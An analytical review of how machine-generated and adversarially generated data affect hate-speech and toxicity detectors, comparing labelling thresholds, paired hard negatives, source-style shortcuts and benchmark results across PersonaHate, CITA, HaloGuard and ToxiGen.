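Requiring more votes produces cleaner "hate" labels, but it removes the difficult texts first. Requiring a unanimous vote would have kept only 30.7% of the hateful HateXplain posts. The loss is likely to be worse for adversarial samples if the judges resemble the detectors, because these samples are selected for being missed by those detectors. In ToxiGen's larger sample, HateBERT missed 59.0% of the ALICE sentences that annotators rated toxic, compared with 26.9% of the ordinary ones. Using HateBERT to confirm the labels would therefore discard most of the valid ALICE sentences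 and keep those it already detects.

In PersonaHate's vote, a hateful text that both moderation tools miss can get at most four votes, so it can pass at the chosen threshold but would fail at five. Texts that fall short stay in the dataset labelled "non-hate", so a stricter threshold would move more subtle hate into the harmless examples. SingGuard's developers instead discard any text whose intended label differs from the one a second model gives it, and later discard those for which a third, larger model disagrees with the existing label. This prevents some wrong labels but also keeps the disputed texts out of the detector's training data.

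An automated judge can also fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. HaloGuard's developers used one to check that translations of harmful requests kept their intent. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, found accurate. They switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

A team with a limited budget for human labelling would probably do best to spend it on texts with split votes. In the *PersonaHate* check, people agreed with 93% of the unanimous "hate" verdicts and 96% of the unanimous "non-hate" ones, so reviewing those would change few labels. The team could also train the detector on the share of votes, so that a text with four votes out of six gets a target of 0.67 instead of 1. This keeps disputed texts in the training set and treats them as uncertain, but the detector also learns any bias the judges share.

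### Hard negatives and paired examples

A detector also needs hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, so that it cannot separate the two classes by topic or vocabulary alone. *HALOGUARD 1.0* tries to supply them systematically. It divides a written safety policy into 2,940 narrow subjects. For each harmful subject, it lists the words shared with legitimate uses and the legitimate uses a detector is most likely to confuse with it, which for arson include fire investigation and forensic science. A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless counterpart together. The counterpart keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as journalism, history, law or medicine. Because the risky words appear in both requests, they no longer predict the label.

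The developers distinguish these near misses from false alarms on everyday requests, which can occur because a detector was trained on too little ordinary text. They therefore added a second group of harmless examples, on subjects such as schoolwork, programming and daily life. The final dataset of 1.26 million requests is 35.0% harmful, 47.9% harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17.2% harmless and on everyday subjects. They applied the same disguises, such as role-play and unusual formatting, to both harmful and harmless requests so that a disguise would not become a sign of harm.

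SingGuard gave definitions of 185 risks to 74 open language models and had each model write pairs of texts, one risky and one harmless with similar surface features. Using many models adds variety, but this method leaves more of the design to them because no one specifies which harmless use to pair with each risk.

Neither project shows how much the pairs themselves help. The smaller HaloGuard model had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks of requests to chatbots, 3.9 points above the best competing model, even before its developers corrected benchmark labels they considered wrong. Its false-positive rate was 4.3%. But its training data differed from its competitors' in many ways, and the developers did not train a version without the pairs. SingGuard's experiments compare two ways of generating the data, both of which use pairs.

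Learning to classify one pipeline's hard negatives correctly evidently does not guarantee good results on another's. SingGuard's largest model had a precision of 95.3% on a benchmark that its developers generated in much the same way as the training data, but 85.8% on one adapted from five other datasets. Given the recall and class sizes, these figures imply false-positive rates of about 4% and 33%. Some of the difference may come from doubtful labels, because the second benchmark's harmless texts came from collections built to study attacks.

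It is also uncertain how well the method would work for hate speech. HaloGuard classifies what a user is asking a chatbot to do, and its developers explicitly exclude insults and hate speech that make no request. A hateful post often has no task whose purpose could be changed. Its natural harmless counterpart would express a different attitude to the same group, or quote the hostile remark to criticise it. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote such pairs by hand. A generator could do the same, but datasets have different rules on quotations and reclaimed slurs, so whether the counterpart counts as harmless would sometimes depend on the dataset.

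### The source shortcut

Suppose a team has 5,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless posts written by people, and adds 10,000 harmful texts from a language model. Every machine-written text in the training set is now harmful, so a detector can label two-thirds of the harmful texts correctly by recognising machine style, without learning anything about harm. Once the detector uses this source shortcut with confidence, its error on the generated texts is close to zero and they hardly affect its weights any more. It will do well on a test set with the same composition, but it gains little on harmful posts written by people, and it may flag a harmless post because the author used a chatbot to tidy it up.

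The shortcut can also work in the opposite direction. If a team generated only harmless examples, perhaps because its language model refuses to write hateful ones, the detector would learn to treat machine style as a sign of harmlessness. It would then tend to miss machine-written hateful text.

Reading the samples is not enough to rule out traces of the generation method. For 90.5% of the machine-generated test statements in ToxiGen, a majority of annotators thought a human had written them. Yet statements from ordinary prompting and from ALICE differ clearly in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. GPT-2 perplexity averaged 105.3 for the ordinary statements and 23.5 for those from ALICE. Detectors may pick up such differences. HateBERT trained on ALICE statements had an AUC of 1.00 on test statements from ALICE and 0.80 on ordinary ones. Trained on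 ordinary statements, it had an AUC of 0.80 on the ALICE statements and 0.95 on the ordinary ones. The two methods may also produce different content, so style need not explain the whole gap.

The simplest protection is to generate both classes with the same models and prompts, as in *PersonaHate*. The classes then no longer differ in whether a person or a machine wrote the text, but they can still differ in which model generated it. The published figures imply that the three commercial models generated about 5% of the hateful texts in the corpus and 23% of the harmless ones. If the balanced training set kept these proportions, a detector could label every text in the commercial models' style harmless and be right about four times out of five. Sampling equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts from each model would remove this cue but make the dataset smaller.

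To make the generated text look less artificial, HaloGuard's generator imitates the length, tone and vocabulary of a real request when it writes a pair, so both halves have a similar style. However, the developers at first translated only the harmful requests, which created a different shortcut. The detector learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged a Chinese sentence about the nice weather with near certainty.

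Translating both halves of each pair reduced the problem but did not solve it. The smaller model still wrongly flags 68.5% of safe requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. The developers attribute this to the small share of harmful examples in those languages (28.7% and 30.1%). That explanation is doubtful, because Chinese, Japanese and Korean have an even smaller share (25.4%) but a false-positive rate of only 22.5%.

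One way to check for a source shortcut is to train a separate classifier to tell machine-written harmful texts from human-written ones. If this classifier does no better than chance, there is probably no strong cue for the detector to use. Success means that a cue exists, although the detector may not be using it.

To test whether a detector relies on machine style, developers need a test set with all four combinations of source (human or machine) and label (harmful or harmless). A detector that does will have high recall on machine-written harmful texts, low recall on human-written ones, and many false alarms on harmless machine-written texts. A test set of only generated harmful texts and human harmless posts would hide the problem, because relying on style gives the right answer on both. Differences in topic or difficulty can produce a similar pattern, so a paired test is more convincing.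 In this test, a language model paraphrases harmless human posts, people confirm that the meaning has not changed, and developers compare the detector's scores before and after. If the scores rise consistently, the detector is reacting to style.

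## A controlled comparison on five Chinese toxicity benchmarks

Kang and colleagues built the CITA pipeline mainly to find weaknesses in existing detectors. They also trained a detector, CITD, on its output and compared it with six detectors trained on human posts, five on one public dataset each and the sixth on a mixture of all five. All seven detectors used the same model, training procedure and number of training texts, so the experiment directly compares generated adversarial data, in-domain data and a public mixture.

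### Seven detectors and five test sets

All seven detectors were made by giving Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, two training passes. They label one text at a time as "safe" or "unsafe". Every training set is half toxic and half harmless. The toxic half of CITD's training set comes from CITA, but the harmless half consists of real posts from the public datasets. Each test set has 1,000 toxic and 500 harmless texts from one of the five datasets.

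The datasets follow different labelling policies. *COLD* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) labels 37,480 comments about race, gender and region from the Chinese sites Zhihu and Weibo as offensive or non-offensive. *SWSR* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) labels 8,969 Weibo comments for sexism only, so abuse unrelated to gender counts as harmless. *SCCD* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labels 38,999 Weibo comments for cyberbullying.

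ToxiCN, the dataset of 12,011 comments from *Facilitating Fine-grained Detection of Chinese Toxic Language* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), defines toxicity more broadly. Comments count as toxic if they contain general offensive language or hate speech, or even if they only report or condemn discrimination. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) built CNTP from ToxiCN in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*. They disguised the toxic words in 2,533 toxic sentences in eight ways, which produced 20,087 toxic texts, and added 2,696 harmless sentences from the same dataset.

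### In-domain data, the mixture and generated data

The table gives accuracy in percent. Each column is a detector, named after its training data, and each row is a test set.

| Test set | COLD | SWSR | SCCD | CNTP | ToxiCN | Mixture of all five | CITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 94.33 | 47.87 | 78.87 | 70.47 | 81.00 | 90.80 | 88.80 |
| SWSR | 85.47 | 82.73 | 84.53 | 76.27 | 85.60 | 90.60 | 91.33 |
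| SCCD | 60.87 | 43.20 | 89.67 | 70.40 | 82.20 | 84.93 | 93.73 |
| CNTP | 50.93 | 49.47 | 86.67 | 97.60 | 96.53 | 98.53 | 94.53 |
| ToxiCN | 72.67 | 52.20 | 84.27 | 77.33 | 88.07 | 89.27 | 91.47 |
| Average | 72.85 | 55.09 | 84.80 | 78.41 | 86.68 | 90.83 | 91.97 |

The averages in the last row come from Kang and colleagues. The other averages, differences and counts of texts discussed here are new calculations from their table.

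The five single-dataset detectors average 90.48% on their own datasets and 71.84% on the others, only five points above the 66.7% that labelling every text toxic would score. Much of the gap comes from the SWSR-trained detector, which scores between 43.20% and 52.20% on the other four test sets, probably because SWSR's labelling policy teaches it to treat insults unrelated to gender as non-toxic. Without this detector, the averages are 92.4% and 77.8%.

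Fine-tuning on SWSR may even have made Qwen3-8B worse at recognising other kinds of abuse. *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model without fine-tuning was 74.03% accurate on COLD's official test set and 71.44% on ToxiCN's. These figures would be about 68% and 75% if the sets had twice as many toxic texts as harmless ones, as in Kang and colleagues' tests. The SWSR-trained detector reached 47.87% and 52.20% in those tests.

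The COLD-trained detector's poor result on SCCD (60.87%) agrees with an earlier test by Yang, Chen and colleagues, in which a BERT detector trained on COLD caught only 39.0% of SCCD's bullying comments, with a precision of 64.0%. That detector's accuracy would be about 57% on a test with Kang and colleagues' class sizes.

The next table compares CITD with the in-domain detector for each test set and with the mixture, in percentage points.

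| Test set | CITD minus in-domain | CITD minus mixture | Mixture minus in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | −5.53 | −2.00 | −3.53 |
| SWSR | +8.60 | +0.73 | +7.87 |
| SCCD | +4.06 | +8.80 | −4.74 |
| CNTP | −3.07 | −4.00 | +0.93 |
| ToxiCN | +3.40 | +2.20 | +1.20 |
| Average | +1.49 | +1.15 | +0.35 |

CITD beats the in-domain detector on three test sets and loses on two. Its largest win is on SWSR, where the in-domain detector is weak. Detectors trained on COLD, SCCD and ToxiCN also beat the SWSR-trained detector on its own test set, by 1.8 to 2.9 points. SWSR is hard to learn from because Jiang and colleagues' annotators sometimes needed to read the original post to judge a comment, which a detector that sees only the comment can't do.

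The mixture is a better comparison for CITD because it also produces one detector for all five datasets. CITD's average is 1.1 points higher than the mixture's, and its scores are more even. Its lowest score is 88.80%, on COLD, while the mixture drops to 84.93% on SCCD.

### Chance and the choice of test texts

With 1,500 test texts and an accuracy of about 92%, sampling error is about 1.4 points either way. The sampling error for the difference between two detectors is about 2.1 points on most of these tests if their mistakes are unrelated, and less if they tend to fail on the same texts. All five differences between CITD and the in-domain detectors are larger than this. CITD's lead over the mixture on SWSR could easily be chance, and the differences on COLD and ToxiCN are borderline. Only its lead on SCCD and its deficit on CNTP are clearly too large to be explained by sampling error. Its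 average lead of 1.1 points has a sampling error of about 0.9.

Training also adds variation, because the same model and data produce a slightly different detector each time. Kang and colleagues report one accuracy for each combination, with no measure of this variation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B three times and found a standard deviation of 0.22 points on COLD and 0.54 on ToxiCN. If Kang and colleagues' runs varied similarly, two detectors trained on equally good data could differ by about 1.5 points on ToxiCN. CITD could vary more, because retraining the generator would also change the training texts.

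Kang and colleagues' test sets also seem unusually easy. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 82.25% on COLD and 82.08% on ToxiCN, well below the in-domain scores of 94.33% and 88.07% in the table. The different class sizes do not explain the gap, since adjusting for them changes Li and colleagues' results by less than half a point. A better training run is also unlikely to explain the gap on COLD, because BERT, RoBERTa and two Llama models all score between 81% and 83% on the official test set.

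The way COLD was labelled may explain part of CITD's 5.53-point deficit. Deng, Zhou and colleagues had three people label each comment in the official test set, but they labelled the training set semi-automatically. A classifier predicted the labels, and people checked about 10% of each batch. If at least 90% of the checked labels were right, the rest of the batch kept the classifier's labels. A detector trained on these labels can learn the classifier's mistakes, which would raise its score on test texts labelled in the same way. If Kang and colleagues took their test texts from COLD's training set, some of the deficit would come from CITD not having learned those mistakes.

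### Why SCCD matters so much

CITD labels 6,898 of the 7,500 test texts correctly, 86 more than the mixture. CITD is ahead by 132 texts on SCCD alone, but the mixture is ahead by 46 on the other four test sets together, where it averages 92.30% and CITD 91.53%. If any test set other than SCCD is left out, CITD stays ahead by between 0.9 and 2.4 points.

Kang and colleagues suggest that CITA's samples help because they teach the detector about implicit toxicity, where the reader has to infer the hostility. If so, the benefit on SCCD is surprising, because Yang, Chen and colleagues classify 88% of its bullying comments as explicit. In ToxiCN, 45% of the toxic comments are implicit or report discrimination, yet CITD leads the mixture by only 2.20 points. Both datasets label how openly a toxic comment expresses its hostility, so Kang and colleagues could test their explanation by measuring accuracy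 separately for explicit and implicit comments.

Conflicting labels may explain more of the result. In Yang, Chen and colleagues' examples, a comment that swears about losing a game is harmless, but Lu and colleagues give an almost identical comment as an example of toxic language. A detector trained on a mixture of the two datasets has to average their labeling policies. Only part of the mixture follows SCCD's policy, which would explain why this detector scores 4.74 points below the SCCD-trained one on SCCD's test set.

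COLD and ToxiCN also conflict over comments that report or condemn discrimination. COLD labels a comment that describes discrimination against women at work and calls it wrong "anti-bias", which is a non-offensive category. In ToxiCN, comments that report or condemn discrimination make up 14% of the toxic class. These comments are also hard to classify. Deng, Zhou and colleagues' original detector correctly classified only 38.32% of the anti-bias comments, compared with 89.29% of the other non-offensive ones.

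CITD's training set has fewer such contradictions. CITA's judge gives low scores to harmless replies and to swearing, so casual swearing and reports of discrimination should be rare in the toxic half, though they can still appear among the real harmless posts. CITD may therefore benefit from more consistent labelling, whether or not its toxic examples are difficult. Researchers could test this by having CITA's judge and annotators check the toxic posts in the mixture, removing those they consider harmless, and retraining the detector on the rest. If the retrained detector matched CITD on SCCD, the adversarial samples would not be needed to explain CITD's lead.

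Automatic labelling might also favour CITD. Yang, Chen and colleagues had a language model label most of SCCD's comments after people checked a smaller selection from the same discussion and found at least 90% of its labels correct. CITA's rewards also come from a language model, and the two models may classify similar comments as toxic. But the detector trained on SCCD learned directly from its labels and still scored 4.06 points lower than CITD, so automatic labelling can be at most part of the explanation.

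The disguised spellings from CITA's third stage probably contributed little on this test set. Yang, Chen and colleagues had already removed emoji from the comments and converted traditional characters to simplified ones, which undoes two of CITA's four kinds of disguise.

### The human posts behind the generated ones

Kang and colleagues gave every detector the same number of training texts, but CITD also depends on the 12,242 toxic posts used to train its generator. Each of the five datasets supplied between 18% and 24% of the full collection, which includes the posts kept for evaluation. CITD therefore combines real and generated data, and its generator was trained on posts from every dataset used in the tests.

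The other detectors probably learned from far fewer toxic posts. SWSR has only 3,093 sexist comments, and 1,000 of them are in the test set, which leaves 2,093 for training. All the training sets are the same size and half toxic, so none can have more than 2,093 toxic texts unless Kang and colleagues repeated some of SWSR's. At that size, the mixture would contain about a sixth as many human-written toxic posts as the generator was given, and the COLD-trained detector would have used about 13% of the offensive comments available for training.

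This limit makes the comparison fair in one sense, because the detectors learn from equal amounts of text. But a team with a large labelled dataset would use more than 2,093 toxic posts, and its in-domain detector might be better than the one in the table. The experiment also doesn't account for the work of building CITA, which required contexts for thousands of posts, reinforcement learning and human checks of the output. A team that already has 12,242 labelled toxic posts could train a detector on all of them and an equal number of harmless ones. Kang and colleagues do not include such a detector, so the table cannot show whether using those posts for generation produces a better detector than training on them directly.

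SWSR's size also implies that some test posts were used to build the generator. Kang and colleagues kept 2,465 SWSR posts for training and evaluating the generator. Together with the 1,000 toxic test posts, that makes 3,465, but SWSR has only 3,093 sexist comments. If all of these posts came from the released dataset, at least 372 must have been in both groups. The official test split cannot have supplied the 1,000 toxic posts, because it holds only about 900 comments, roughly a third of them sexist.

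Kang and colleagues removed direct overlaps between their training data and the test sets. This would catch exact copies, but not the close variations that a generator can write after learning from a test post. The overlap probably had little effect on the SWSR result, because CITD beats the mixture there by only 0.73 points, but it does make SWSR a poor test of whether CITD can handle unfamiliar posts.

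CNTP has a similar problem that favours the other detectors. About 44% of ToxiCN's comments reappear in CNTP, with the toxic ones disguised and the harmless ones unchanged. Each toxic sentence has about eight disguised versions, so a random split can put one version in the training set and another in the test set. A check for exact copies would miss this too. The ToxiCN-trained detector scores 96.53% on CNTP but 88.07% on ToxiCN itself. Its training data may include the original forms of some of CNTP's toxic sentences. Every toxic sentence in CNTP also contains a toxic word or phrase that Yang, Cui and colleagues could identify and disguise, which may make these sentences easier to detect than the average toxic comment in ToxiCN.

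Only the toxic sentences in CNTP have disguised words, so a detector trained on CNTP can also score well there by treating strange spelling as a sign of toxicity. That would help explain why the detector scores 97.60% on CNTP but 70% to 77% on the other test sets. The models that disguise words in CITA's third stage learned from CNTP as well, yet CITD still finishes 4.00 points behind the mixture on CNTP. The repeated sentences and the spelling cue make this deficit weak evidence that real toxic posts are better training data.

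Kang and colleagues conclude that generated data complement training on a benchmark's own data but do not replace it. Their experiment, however, tests replacement. CITD replaces the mixture's real toxic posts with generated texts, and the table includes no detector trained on the full mixture plus generated texts. CITD and the mixture do well on different test sets, so combining their training data would plausibly help. But the added texts might also improve results on SCCD and hurt them on COLD or CNTP, as replacing the toxic posts did.

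The table also doesn't show whether the samples have to be adversarial. A detector trained on output from CITA's first stage, before any reward for evasion, would share CITD's source of human posts and generator model. The difference between the two detectors' results would measure the benefit of making the samples harder to detect. To measure transfer, Kang and colleagues could exclude one dataset from the generator, the rewriting models and the harmless examples, and test CITD on that dataset. They would have to exclude CNTP and ToxiCN together.

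### Evidence against a dominant source shortcut

In CITD's training set, every toxic text is machine-generated and every harmless text was written by a person. This composition is the most likely to make a detector learn to separate texts by source instead of toxicity. People wrote the original posts in both classes of the five test sets, so a detector that relied only on machine style would label nearly everything safe and score about 33%.

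CITD scores 92%, so it must have caught at least 4,398 of the 5,000 toxic test texts (88%), even if it labelled all 2,500 harmless ones correctly. The same calculation gives a minimum of 83% for COLD alone and 92% for CNTP alone. A detector that relied mainly on the style of machine-generated text could not catch this many, so CITD must be using features that human-written toxic posts share with the generated ones.

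The generator's training probably helped. It had learned to imitate real toxic posts from the same datasets as the harmless examples, so its output may have had few obvious signs of machine authorship. Li and colleagues' tests also show that Qwen3-8B could recognise much toxic language before any fine-tuning, which gave CITD another way to separate the classes.

CITD may still use a weaker shortcut, by recognising toxicity but also scoring any text in the generator's style as somewhat more likely to be toxic. The test sets contain no harmless texts written by a language model, so the results do not show how often CITD would flag one.

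### The missing false-positive rates

Accuracy on these test sets does not show how often CITD flags harmless posts. It makes 602 errors, so its false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all were missed toxic posts, to 24%, if all were false alarms. Kang and colleagues do not separate the results of any detector into toxic and harmless posts.

This matters for the comparison because the test sets have twice as many toxic texts as harmless ones, which favours detectors that flag more. For example, if CITD caught 4 percentage points more of the toxic texts than the mixture but also flagged 4.6 points more of the harmless ones, it would be ahead by 1.1 points on these tests, its actual lead. On a test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, it would be 0.3 points behind.

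Yang, Cui and colleagues observed a much larger shift of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on ten examples from CNTP and tested it on three kinds of disguise. The share of toxic texts it caught rose from an average of 61.0% to 97.3%, but its false-positive rate rose from 2.71% to 30.59%. At these rates, its accuracy would rise from 73% to 88% on a test with Kang and colleagues' class sizes, but would fall from 94% to 72% with nine harmless posts for every toxic one, which is closer to the mix on a real platform.

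CITD was trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, so it may not have the same problem. Kang and colleagues could find out without training any new detectors, by counting how many of the 500 harmless texts in each test set each detector flagged.

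## What generated data add on English hate-speech benchmarks

CITA's generator learned from all five Chinese datasets, so English studies test transfer more directly. In *PersonaHate*, researchers trained twelve models on 67,452 generated texts and tested them on four benchmarks. None of the texts came from those benchmarks, although the researchers used one of them, HateXplain, to choose a labelling threshold.

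### Three human-written benchmarks and one generated

HateXplain consists of posts from Twitter and Gab. MHS (Measuring Hate Speech) consists of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and the researchers converted its graded hate scores into two classes. Davidson consists of tweets labelled hateful, offensive or neither. The researchers removed the offensive texts from both HateXplain and Davidson, which cut Davidson from 24,783 tweets to 5,593. Scores on these two benchmarks therefore do not measure how well a detector separates hate speech from text that is only offensive.

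Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the fourth benchmark, HateBenchSet, in *HateBench* by having six language models write positive, neutral and negative texts about 34 identity groups. Two researchers labelled each text and a third settled disagreements. Excluding refusals, the set contains 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts.

HateBenchSet closely resembles PersonaHate's training data. The two projects share authors, a list of 34 groups and the United Nations' definition of hate speech, and both used models to generate favourable and unfavourable statements about each group. A detector could do well on both sets by learning to tell whether a text is favourable or unfavourable to a group. That would help less on real posts, where people also quote, joke and swear without attacking anyone. However, none of HateBenchSet's six generators wrote any of PersonaHate's texts, so HateBenchSet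 is not quite in-domain data.

Detectors that do well on HateBenchSet may not do as well on text from newer models either. Shen and colleagues found that Perspective, Google's moderation tool, had an F1 of 87.8% on GPT-3.5 texts but 62.1% on GPT-4 texts, partly because GPT-4 used more profanity in harmless texts. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats the study with more recent models. The newly added OpenAI models produced no hate speech, while Mistral produced the most.

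### Detectors trained only on generated text

The researchers trained four general-purpose networks on the generated texts, with no other hate-speech data. The table compares their F1 scores, in percent, with those of four existing detectors trained on human-written text. The last column was calculated for this report from the published scores. Each score for the newly trained detectors is an average of five training runs.

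| Detector | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS | Mean of the three human-written sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generated data only* | | | | | |
| BERT | 86.9 | 64.5 | 74.3 | 67.8 | 68.9 |
| RoBERTa | 87.1 | 66.7 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 88.9 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 73.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 86.8 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 59.6 |
| *Human-written data* | | | | | |
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
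| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 | 63.7 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 77.1 |

Both Detoxify models were trained on Wikipedia comments, and the RoBERTa version was also trained on comments from news sites. Their training data included none of the four benchmarks, so they show how well the same kind of network does when trained on human-written text from other platforms. On the human-written benchmarks, BERT does 0.7 points worse with generated data than with Wikipedia comments, and RoBERTa does 1.3 points better with generated data than Detoxify-RoBERTa does. On HateBenchSet, BERT and RoBERTa do 11.5 and 9.0 points better with generated data. A team without suitable labelled posts could therefore use generated text instead of comments from another platform with little loss in performance.

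LFTW-RoBERTa is the detector that Vidgen and colleagues trained on texts their annotators wrote to fool it. It beats the RoBERTa trained on generated text by 3.4 points on the human-written sets, but one of those sets, the Davidson tweets, was among the 11 public datasets used in its first round of training. Without Davidson, its lead shrinks to 1.3 points.

DeBERTa-v3 is also much faster than a large language model. It classifies 520 texts a second on one GPU, compared with 47 for Qwen3-32B and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's API. Without fine-tuning, those two models average 75.9 and 75.2 on the human-written benchmarks, only about two points more than DeBERTa-v3.

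### Existing detectors after fine-tuning

Most teams already have a detector, so they care more about what generated data add to earlier training. The researchers fine-tuned the four existing detectors and four general language models on the same generated texts. The next table gives the change in F1 in percentage points, calculated from the scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS | Mean of the three human-written sets |
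|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +1.5 | +5.4 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +2.0 | +2.7 | −2.6 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | −3.2 | −1.0 | +4.1 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | +2.4 | −6.2 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +58.8 | +57.9 | +57.0 | +59.4 | +58.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +39.5 | +34.9 | +49.7 | +31.8 | +38.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +6.6 | +51.3 | +39.8 | +25.8 | +39.0 |
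| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.5 | +7.8 | +8.2 | +7.2 | +7.7 |

Nearly all of the benefit to the four existing detectors is on machine-written text. On average, they gain 8.3 points on HateBenchSet and 0.5 points on the human-written benchmarks, where five of their twelve results get worse.

The researchers report a statistically significant gain for every model in its average over all four benchmarks, but that average can hide losses. Cardiff-RoBERTa's gain of 0.5 points, for example, combines a large gain on HateBenchSet with an average loss on real posts. The paper also gives LFTW-RoBERTa's average after fine-tuning as both 78.1 and 77.3, and this 0.8-point difference is as large as most of the average changes on human-written text.

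After fine-tuning, all four detectors score between 86.8 and 87.8 on HateBenchSet, about the same as BERT and RoBERTa trained on generated text alone, so their earlier training on human-written data makes no visible difference there. It still matters on the human-written benchmarks, where their averages range from 69.8 (Detoxify-RoBERTa) to 76.3 (Cardiff-RoBERTa). Generated data may help more with subjects missing from a detector's earlier training, as in *PersonaHate*'s separate test on newly emerging topics.

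The three smallest language models' gains look large because they started with such low scores. Labelling every text hateful would give an F1 of about 63% on HateBenchSet and 40% on Davidson. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 24.6% and 5.4% before fine-tuning, so it must have missed most of the hateful texts. Fine-tuning on any reasonable set of labelled examples would probably have fixed much of this problem.

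The results for Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence that generated data can help on real posts. The model already averaged 70.7% before fine-tuning and gained 7 to 8 points on every benchmark. It now averages 75.9% on the human-written sets. Llama Guard 3, a safety model that Meta built from the same network, averages 70.6% on those sets but still scores higher on HateXplain. The even gains suggest that Llama-3.1-8B learned to recognise more than the style of generated text. It may already have been able to interpret most of the texts and learned from fine-tuning where to separate hateful from harmless. If so, a smaller set of human-labelled posts might have had a similar effect, but the researchers did not test this.

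The researchers compared broad and narrow sets of generated data. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 28.1% on twelve HateBenchSet groups on which it performed poorly. Fine-tuning a separate model for each group on about 2,000 texts about that group raised the average to 55.6%, and training one model on the full generated set raised it to 79.9%. The researchers conclude that examples about one group help a detector recognise hate against others. That is plausible, but the full set is also about 34 times as large as each narrow one, which may explain some of the difference.

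### Cardiff-RoBERTa's loss on Davidson

Cardiff-RoBERTa's F1 on Davidson fell from 90.8% to 84.6%, the largest loss in the experiment. The starting score was high because the model had been trained on Davidson. The model's documentation, Cardiff NLP's *twitter-roberta-base-hate-latest*, lists Davidson among the 13 fine-tuning datasets, under the title "Automated Hate Speech Detection".

Like the *PersonaHate* researchers, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) dropped the offensive tweets in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*. They kept 5,451 of the others, using 4,360 for training and validation and 1,091 for testing. If both projects selected the same tweets, about 78% of the benchmark had already been used to train or validate Cardiff-RoBERTa.

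But memorised tweets explain only a small part of the high score. The accuracy and macro F1 in Cardiff NLP's documentation match a test on the 1,091 held-out tweets and imply an F1 of about 88.9% for the hateful class, only 1.9 points below the score on the whole benchmark. Most of the advantage must come from what Cardiff-RoBERTa learned about Davidson's subjects, language and labelling policy, which also applies to tweets it has not seen. Fine-tuning on generated texts with different labels seems to have overwritten some of that knowledge.

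Cardiff-RoBERTa had also trained on tweets from HateXplain and MHS, so HateBenchSet was the only benchmark entirely new to it. Its results therefore show the effect of adding generated data to a detector already trained on in-domain data. It improved on HateXplain and MHS, so adding generated data does not always hurt performance, but its average over the three benchmarks still fell.

### Whether adversarial generation teaches more

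PersonaHate's text was not generated to fool a detector. The ToxiGen experiment by Hartvigsen and colleagues allows a comparison of ordinary and adversarial generation. They fine-tuned HateBERT and a RoBERTa toxicity detector separately on three training sets: statements from ALICE, which steers GPT-3 towards text that a detector misjudges; an equal number of statements from ordinary prompting; and the two sets combined.

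Three of the test sets are human-written. SocialBiasFrames contains social-media posts. ImplicitHateCorpus contains hateful and harmless tweets, almost all without slurs or swearwords. DynaHate contains the texts from Vidgen and colleagues' adversarial rounds. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Detector and test set | No fine-tuning | ALICE | Ordinary prompting | Both |
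|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| HateBERT, ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| HateBERT, DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| HateBERT, ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa, SocialBiasFrames | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, DynaHate | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
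| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

As in *PersonaHate*, the gains are much larger on generated text than on human-written text. With both kinds of training data, HateBERT's AUC rises by 0.39 on ToxiGen's test statements and by an average of 0.12 on the human-written sets. RoBERTa's rises by 0.36 and 0.06. Even the best detector's AUC on human-written text is still only 0.71.

Training RoBERTa on ALICE's statements gives slightly better results than training it on ordinary ones, by 0.01 to 0.03 on all three human-written sets. For HateBERT, ALICE's statements are better by 0.01 on SocialBiasFrames but worse by 0.01 on ImplicitHateCorpus and 0.05 on DynaHate. The lack of a consistent gain for HateBERT is surprising because ALICE used HateBERT to steer the generation, so its statements should target HateBERT's own errors. The average difference across the six comparisons is zero.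 Hartvigsen and colleagues report one result for each combination, so the small differences could come from chance in training.

On ToxiGen's own test statements, training on ALICE's statements gives scores 0.05 higher for HateBERT and 0.02 higher for RoBERTa. But ALICE also generated some of the test statements, so the higher scores are not evidence of better performance on real posts.

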